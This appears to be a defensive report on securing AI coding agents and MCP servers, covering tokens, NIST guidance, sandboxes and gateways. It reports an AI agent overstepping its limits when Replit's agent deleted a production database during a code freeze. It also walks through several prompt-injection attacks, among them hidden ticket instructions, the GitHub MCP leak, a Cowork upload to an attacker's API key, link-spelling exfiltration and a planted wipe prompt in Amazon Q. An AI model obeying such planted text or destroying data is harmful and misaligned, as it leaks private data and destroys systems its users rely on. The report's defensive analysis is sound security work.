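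Later the same month, Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) described another weakness in the Azure server, which let an unauthenticated attacker on the same network run code on it and steal its credentials. Token Security warns that an attacker could take over the victim's whole Azure environment, a stronger claim than Microsoft's advisory makes about the token leak. The damage from either attack depends on what the company has allowed the server's identity to do.

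### Moving consent from the employee to the company

If each of the company's 40 managed plugins had one remote server, the ordinary flow would show 40 consent pages to each of 2,000 developers, or 80,000 in total. Few developers would read the later ones carefully. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that a company's administrators, rather than individual users, should decide which outside applications may reach its data.

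An extension to the protocol, stable since 18 June according to AI Beat (2026), now allows this. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the extension relies on the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in to email and other work tools. Maria signs in to her coding agent with her work account. When the agent needs the tracker server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider, which checks the company's policy before issuing one. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* summarises the statement as "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". The agent exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token, and Maria sees no consent page.

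If the policy doesn't cover Maria, her agent never gets a token. The identity provider can also keep a central record of who got access to which server through which client. That record doesn't include individual tool calls, so it would show that Maria's agent had access to the tracker that afternoon, but not which tickets the agent opened.

Revocation is probably slower than the maintainers' promise that it takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". The identity provider can refuse new statements at once, but an MCP server that only checks a token's signature and expiry will still accept a token issued a few minutes earlier. If tokens last an hour, a dismissed employee's agent could keep working for most of that hour, or longer if it also holds a refresh token. A company that needs a faster cut-off has to make the MCP server check whether a token has been revoked, or issue tokens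 that last minutes instead of hours.

The extension is also opt-in, and support varies by client. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and the large identity provider Okta have adopted it. The flow doesn't determine which account the MCP server uses on the tracker, so a company could adopt the extension and still find `tracker-bot` in every log entry.

### What NIST is working on

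The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began consulting on agent identity in February 2026. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is mostly a list of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last only as long as a task and how an organisation should issue and revoke the agent's keys. If every session gets a new identity, a thief can do little with an old one, but the company needs a way to connect hundreds of short-lived identities in its logs to one developer.

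More than 600 responses arrived. In August NIST published a blog post on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST's post warned against sharing credentials, depending on long-lived keys, giving agents more access than they need and asking people to approve too many actions. People who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex, so a person's approval is not always the safest check.

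The post also covers the example company's situation, in which an agent runs on a laptop with all of the user's rights. According to @IT's detailed Japanese account, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and is hard to track in a central directory. NIST expects people to keep using local agents and recommends running them in strict sandboxes.

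DPoP, one of the existing standards that NIST names, makes a stolen token harder to use. The client uses a private key to sign a new proof for each request, and the service accepts the token only with a proof signed by that key. If the Azure server's token had worked this way, an attacker who recorded it would still have lacked the key. DPoP doesn't help if the attacker runs code on the machine that holds the key, or persuades the legitimate agent to make the request.

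On 27 October NIST followed with ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these tenets each agent has its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The third arrangement in the comparison above fits the tenets best. But they are guidance in a blog post, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten. NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but for now a company that wants to follow the tenets has to put together much of the solution itself.

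### When an authorised agent follows the wrong instructions

Suppose the example company has done all of this, so Maria's agent has its own identity, the tracker server holds a separate token that names both her and the agent, and each token expires after an hour. An outsider then files a public ticket that ends with a hidden instruction to find the internal ticket about an unreleased product and paste its text into a comment.

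Maria asks her agent to summarise the new tickets, and the agent follows the hidden line. The MCP server checks the first token and confirms that it is valid, was issued for this server and permits reading and commenting. The tracker checks the second token and confirms that both Maria and her agent may read the internal ticket and comment on the public one. The internal ticket's text then appears in a public comment, where the outsider can read it. The log correctly records that Maria's agent, acting for Maria, wrote the comment at 14:03, but it has no field for the outsider whose instruction caused the comment.

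SpruceID, which sells identity software, argues that an agent's permissions limit what it can do even when an injection succeeds. Here, the company's agent may only read and comment, so the outsider couldn't have made it delete the project. The company can also suspend that one agent within minutes and find every comment it wrote, which it couldn't have done with `tracker-bot`.

Narrower permissions would reduce the damage further. Following Hardy, the company could issue a token for each task that covers only the tickets the task needs. A token for summarizing new public tickets would not let the agent read internal tickets or post comments, so the attack would fail. NIST has pointed to a related idea, a "flight plan" in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the agent is stopped if it leaves that range. Both approaches require someone to know at the start what the task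 will need. That is realistic for a routine summary, but a developer who asks an agent to find out why logins fail can't list the relevant tickets beforehand.

A narrow token can also include the rights an attacker needs. If Maria asks the agent to answer ticket 4182, its token must let it comment on that ticket. An instruction hidden in the ticket could make the agent include a password from her laptop in its answer, and nothing in the token would indicate that the password should stay on the laptop.

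## How much damage can one compromised tool do?

A narrow token limits what an attacker can do on the tracker, but it doesn't protect the other secrets on Maria's laptop. The blast radius of a compromised tool depends on how many machines it reaches, how many credentials it can use on each one, what those credentials permit, and how long they keep working. These factors are separate from the likelihood of a company-wide compromise.

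The damage a compromised tool can do depends on the credentials it can reach as well as the number of machines it runs on. A hostile tool on 2,000 laptops may get access only to tokens for reading public tickets, while the same tool on one administrator's laptop may get access to a key that can delete the company's cloud servers.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes everything an agent can reach from its effective blast radius, the harm still possible after the company's controls take effect. It also defines a maximum completed effect, the worst thing the agent can finish before another person or system has to make a decision. If the tracker deletes a project only after a second employee agrees, Maria's agent can request the deletion but not complete it. The agent can still read every ticket she can, and a later approval can't undo that.

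### What local and remote tools can reach

A local server or a hook runs with the developer's permissions and can run code without the model calling it. Red Hat warns that a hostile start-up hook can read cloud credentials, install packages and set itself up to keep running, so the attacker may still have access after the developer removes the plugin.

A remote server receives only what the agent sends it. To get more, its operator has to get the model to use another tool. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a weather tool whose reply contains an instruction to look up all users' email addresses in a database that the agent can access but the tool can't, and to include them in the agent's next response.

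The damage a remote server can do therefore depends on which other tools are connected. A hostile reply can do little in a session that offers only ticket search. If the agent can also run shell commands, the same reply may give the attacker the files that a hostile local server could have read directly, provided the model follows the reply's instructions and no other control stops it.

The example company could run one tracker server on its own machine for everybody. This would keep the server's code off the laptops, but an attacker who took over that machine could record each developer's token as it arrived and compromise up to 2,000 accounts.

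### Three ingredients of a data leak

To steal data by manipulating an agent, an outsider needs a way to get text in front of the model, private data that the agent can read, and a way to send that data out. This combination is best known as the "lethal trifecta", a name from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025).

Suppose a session at the example company has 12 tools:

- Four read text that outsiders can write: public tickets, incoming email, web pages and package documentation.
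- Five read private data: internal tickets, source code, local files, chat history and a customer database.
- Three send data out: ticket comments, outgoing email and uploads to a file-sharing service.

Any tool from each group completes a path for a leak, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible paths.

| What the company removes | Calculation | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 5 × 3 | 60 |
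| One source of private data | 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
| One source of outside text | 3 × 5 × 3 | 45 |
| One outward channel | 4 × 5 × 2 | 40 |
| Every outward channel | 4 × 5 × 0 | 0 |

Some paths are much easier to exploit than others, so the count isn't a probability. But it shows why 12 separate reviews aren't enough. One more outward channel would add 20 paths, even if its reviewers found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone.

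Removing all the sources of outside text or all the private data would also reduce the count to zero. Willison argues that the outward channels are usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. A coding agent has to read the company's code and other people's documentation to do its job. Without outward channels, it can still draft a comment for the developer to post.

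The ways a tool can send data out are easy to overlook, though. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could open, but still let it follow links on pages it had already read. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name with the links. The requests revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

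By the same reasoning, the web reader listed above may also be an outward channel. If so, the session has 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 paths, and 20 remain after the company removes the other three channels.

### A trusted server that carries hostile data

A single server can provide all three ingredients, as Willison noted of GitHub's official MCP server in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with a user who had both public and private repositories. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an outsider could file an issue in the public repository containing instructions for the agent, then wait for the user to ask about open issues.

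When the researchers tried this, the agent read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but the researchers note that many people choose "Always Allow".

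GitHub couldn't have solved the problem by patching the server, because the server's code wasn't at fault. The researchers used their own test repositories and gave no success rate, so their demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack works. Newer models may resist it better.

Invariant Labs suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session. That would have blocked this attack when the agent moved from the public repository to a private one, but it would also hinder a developer fixing a bug that affects two repositories. The rule doesn't stop an agent from copying a local file into the same public repository, because that involves only one repository. Invariant Labs promotes its own product for enforcing the rule, but any system that can inspect the calls could enforce a similar one.

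### Noma's count of risky tools

In May 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published an analysis of eight categories of risky capability in hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), 76 per cent of the MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, and 62 per cent of popular skills had at least one risky characteristic. One in four popular servers let an agent run arbitrary code. The most common risk was the ability to change data or the state of a system, which Noma found in 60 per cent of servers and 57 per cent of skills.

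These figures count what tools can do, not flaws or attacks. The tracker server would probably count towards the 60 per cent because it creates tickets, the job the company installed it to do. Noma also benefits if companies find the numbers alarming, and "hundreds" is a vague sample size.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Like GitHub's server, each of these may be able to leak data without another tool. If the example company's 40 managed plugins each contain one server and are typical of Noma's sample, about 10 of them let the agent run arbitrary code. The administrators could sandbox those first.

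Noma also argues that skills are harder to investigate than MCP servers, because a company can log the calls an agent makes to a server but can't trace a deleted file back to one sentence in a skill. That is a fair point about skills, but MCP servers can have the same problem. A poisoned tool definition influences the model in the same way a skill does, and the log would show only the resulting call.

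### The dispute over Meta's rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have human supervision or another reliable check.

Noma argues that two incidents in July 2025 discredited this rule. In one, a hacker used a GitHub pull request to plant a prompt in Amazon Q, a coding extension for VS Code. The prompt told the agent to wipe the local file system and delete cloud resources. In the other, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, with no attacker involved.

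Neither the Amazon case nor the Replit case is a strong counterexample to Meta's rule. Security Boulevard counts only two of the properties in the Amazon case because no data left the machine, but Meta's third property includes changing something, and deleting files is a change. If the planted prompt counts as untrusted input, the agent had all three. A real weakness of the rule is that it works only if people know which inputs they can trust, and Amazon's customers presumably trusted the extension. As for Replit, Meta says the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes.

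Noma is right that Meta's rule doesn't measure how much damage an agent can do. An agent that can comment on one ticket and an agent that can delete every server both have the rule's third property. Noma proposes limiting an agent's capabilities, autonomy and account permissions. It argues that broad capabilities remain manageable if a person approves the agent's actions, but that depends on how well the person reviews them.

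### Two designs for the example company

Suppose the tracker plugin becomes malicious on all 2,000 laptops. In the first design, its server runs with the developer's rights and can read six standing credentials, for the source code, the cloud account, the package index, a database, the chat service and the tracker. In the second, the server runs in a sandbox that contains a single token, which works only on the tracker and expires within an hour.

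| | Six standing credentials | One tracker-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Machines reached | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Credentials exposed | 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 | 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 |
| What they permit | Whatever each developer may do on six services | Reading and commenting on tickets |
| When they stop working | When the company revokes each one | Within an hour of issue |

If revoking and replacing a credential takes two minutes, doing so for all 12,000 credentials in the first design would take 400 hours of work after an attack. An attacker could use each credential until it was revoked, perhaps to publish a hostile package or create a new account. Revoking the credentials wouldn't undo either, so the company would also have to search six services for changes.

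The second design still exposes the tracker. Between them, 2,000 developers can probably read nearly every internal ticket, including reports of unfixed security flaws. A program that reads 10 tickets a second can copy 36,000 in an hour with one token. The attacker could also post comments containing instructions for other people's agents, and those comments would remain after the token expired.

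A hostile server can also keep its access beyond the one-hour limit, because it receives a fresh token whenever the old one expires for as long as it runs. If an attack starts at 9 a.m. and administrators stop the server at 5 p.m., the attacker has had access for eight hours, and the last token may work until 6 p.m. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate steps because a token can remain valid after the task it was issued for ends, and work already under way can continue after someone revokes a credential.

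The plugin's start-up hook must also run in the sandbox. Otherwise, a hostile update could put code in the hook that reads all the credentials the developer still keeps elsewhere on the laptop.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox added to Claude Code in October 2025. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on file and network access, which also apply to any program that a sandboxed command starts. A command can read and write files in the current project folder but can't change files elsewhere, and its internet traffic has to go through a proxy.

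A program that can read an SSH key can steal it even if it can't change the file, so administrators should check that folders containing keys are unreadable as well as write-protected.

Companies should also check which programs run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* explains that the underlying software can sandbox MCP servers, but Claude Code uses it for the tool that runs shell commands. The product documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, also describes a sandbox for that tool. A company that turns on the sandbox shouldn't assume that its local MCP servers run inside it.

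Schneider estimates that a team already using Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, needs a few days to put its MCP servers in containers with network rules. Even after that, legitimate tasks fail when they need a file or address outside the container's limits. This kind of sandbox also can't stop a server from misusing access it is supposed to have, such as the right to post comments.

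### Network limits

Schneider has found in security reviews that teams often put a server in a container but let it contact any address on the internet. Blocking all outgoing traffic except to listed addresses makes theft much harder. This could have helped with the Azure MCP Server flaw, in which the server sent its token to an attacker's address. But someone has to update the list whenever a server needs to contact a new service.

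Even a short list of permitted domains can let an attacker steal data. In January 2026 PromptArmor found a way to steal files from Claude Cowork, which by default could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own API. The attack gave the agent an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account and told it to upload the user's files there. The restriction didn't stop the upload because Anthropic's API was a permitted destination.

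The example company would have a similar problem if its tracker were a cloud service that other companies also used. A rule that permits the tracker's address may also permit the attacker's account at the same address. The company would need to check the account as well, or use a separate address for its tracker.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised its designs after failures along permitted network paths. Anthropic still argues for fixed limits on files, networks and the execution environment instead of relying only on prompts or the model's judgement. That seems right, because engineers can find and close a hole in a fixed rule.

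OpenAI offers a stricter option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data. It doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's security chief has said the mode is "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful, and recommends it for people at higher risk.

### Narrower tokens and separate sessions

The tracker-only token is an example of a narrow credential. OpenAI goes further and recommends giving the agent separate authority for each task. The agent exchanges that authority for short-lived credentials, each valid for one action on one resource. If getting extra access takes too long, developers may go back to a standing key that always works.

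If a service doesn't support narrow tokens, Willison suggests giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. A thief could still use the credentials, but couldn't reach the production systems or run up an unlimited bill. The agent also couldn't investigate a fault that occurs only in production.

Separate sessions break up dangerous combinations without permanently removing any tool. Maria could summarise public tickets in one session that has no access to internal data. She could then work on internal tickets in a new session that contains no outside text. She would have to repeat some of her instructions, and she couldn't ask the agent to compare a customer's report with an internal ticket. If she pasted the public summary into the internal session, a hidden instruction might come with it.

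Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change within a session. The agent can search the web first, then gain access to internal systems only after losing its ability to communicate externally. This change must be one-way because the agent may already have read a hostile instruction. If it could communicate externally again, it could send out whatever it had learned from the internal systems.

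### Human approval

People seem to be poor at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

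The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If a hostile update showed such a command to all 2,000 developers at the example company and they behaved like the testers, about 1,728 would approve it. The other 272 might report it, which would help the administrators react sooner.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their real projects. Anthropic also has a reason to publish unflattering figures about human review, because it offers an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

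Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models without the extra check succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, and an attacker who targets a current one might do better.

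Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence. He imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent, before running the tests, to download "model files" with a tool that actually steals data. He doesn't see how an automatic check could recognise this, because the step looks like ordinary set-up. The disguised skill files that Yang and colleagues tested used much the same trick.

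Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It remained optional for enterprise customers, whose administrators can require it or turn it off through managed settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Approval probably works better for a few important decisions than for every command. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, but the higher rejection rate doesn't prove they caught more dangers, since people may reject a plan because they want a different design. OpenAI recommends that an approval request state the effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Publish internal ticket 3971 in a public comment" would give Maria more to judge than "Allow `add_comment`?"

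### Gateways that check calls

A gateway is a program that sits between the agents and their MCP servers and checks each call against the company's rules. When Maria's agent tries to post a comment, the gateway identifies the caller and checks whether that person and agent may use `add_comment` on this ticket. It then blocks the call, asks for approval or forwards it, and records the decision in a log that Maria's laptop can't alter.

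The gateway gives the company one place to enforce a rule such as Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session. But it can check only the calls that pass through it. A local server that reads a key and sends it directly to an attacker bypasses the gateway, and so does a hook. The company therefore still needs a sandbox and network limits on the laptop.

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* describes the controls one team developed for a multi-agent system. The article divides protection into four layers: how a tool handles its inputs, who can reach the test and administration pages around it, what the server can contact, and whether its tool definitions have changed. According to the article, a gateway helps with only two of these layers, and only partly. While assessing its own system, the team found a testing program open to the internal network without authentication. The team closed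 that access in 20 minutes, but a gateway in front of the tools wouldn't have blocked it.

The proposed gateway also compares hashes of tool definitions, as Fogel recommends for MCP clients, but it accepts cosmetic changes automatically and holds only other changes for human review. This keeps reviewers from approving hundreds of trivial edits without reading them. However, a program that mainly compares input formats may classify a new sentence in a tool's description as cosmetic, and that sentence could be an instruction to the model. The gateway should therefore hold any new wording for review.

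The article recommends monitoring which addresses each server contacts and how much data it moves. The gateway can then raise an alarm if a file-search tool contacts an unknown domain. This monitoring needs two to three weeks of traffic to establish a baseline. If a server is already stealing data during those weeks, the baseline may include the theft as normal traffic.

The article's network example shows how hard it is to write a narrow rule. Its comment describes access only to the internal services the server needs, but the rule permits encrypted web traffic to every address that begins with 10, or about 16.8 million. The rule would stop the server from sending stolen data directly to most of the internet, but a compromised server could still attack many of the company's other systems.

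Large companies have adopted similar designs. Amazon and Uber presented their gateways at an MCP conference in New York in April 2026, and Pinterest uses several specialised servers with one registry and two layers of authorisation. InfoQ reports no measured effect for any of them, such as attacks blocked, legitimate calls stopped or time added to each call. Adoption by these companies is evidence that the design can work at their scale, but not that it reduces the damage from a compromised tool. A gateway that holds credentials for many services also becomes a valuable target.

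The example company can measure part of the effect itself. It could file a test ticket that tells the agent to copy a harmless marker from an internal ticket into a public comment, and record which control stops it. It could then pretend the tracker server is hostile and time how long it takes for every copy to stop and every token to be refused. OpenAI recommends drills for a compromised tool and an attempted data theft before a company gives its agents broad autonomy.
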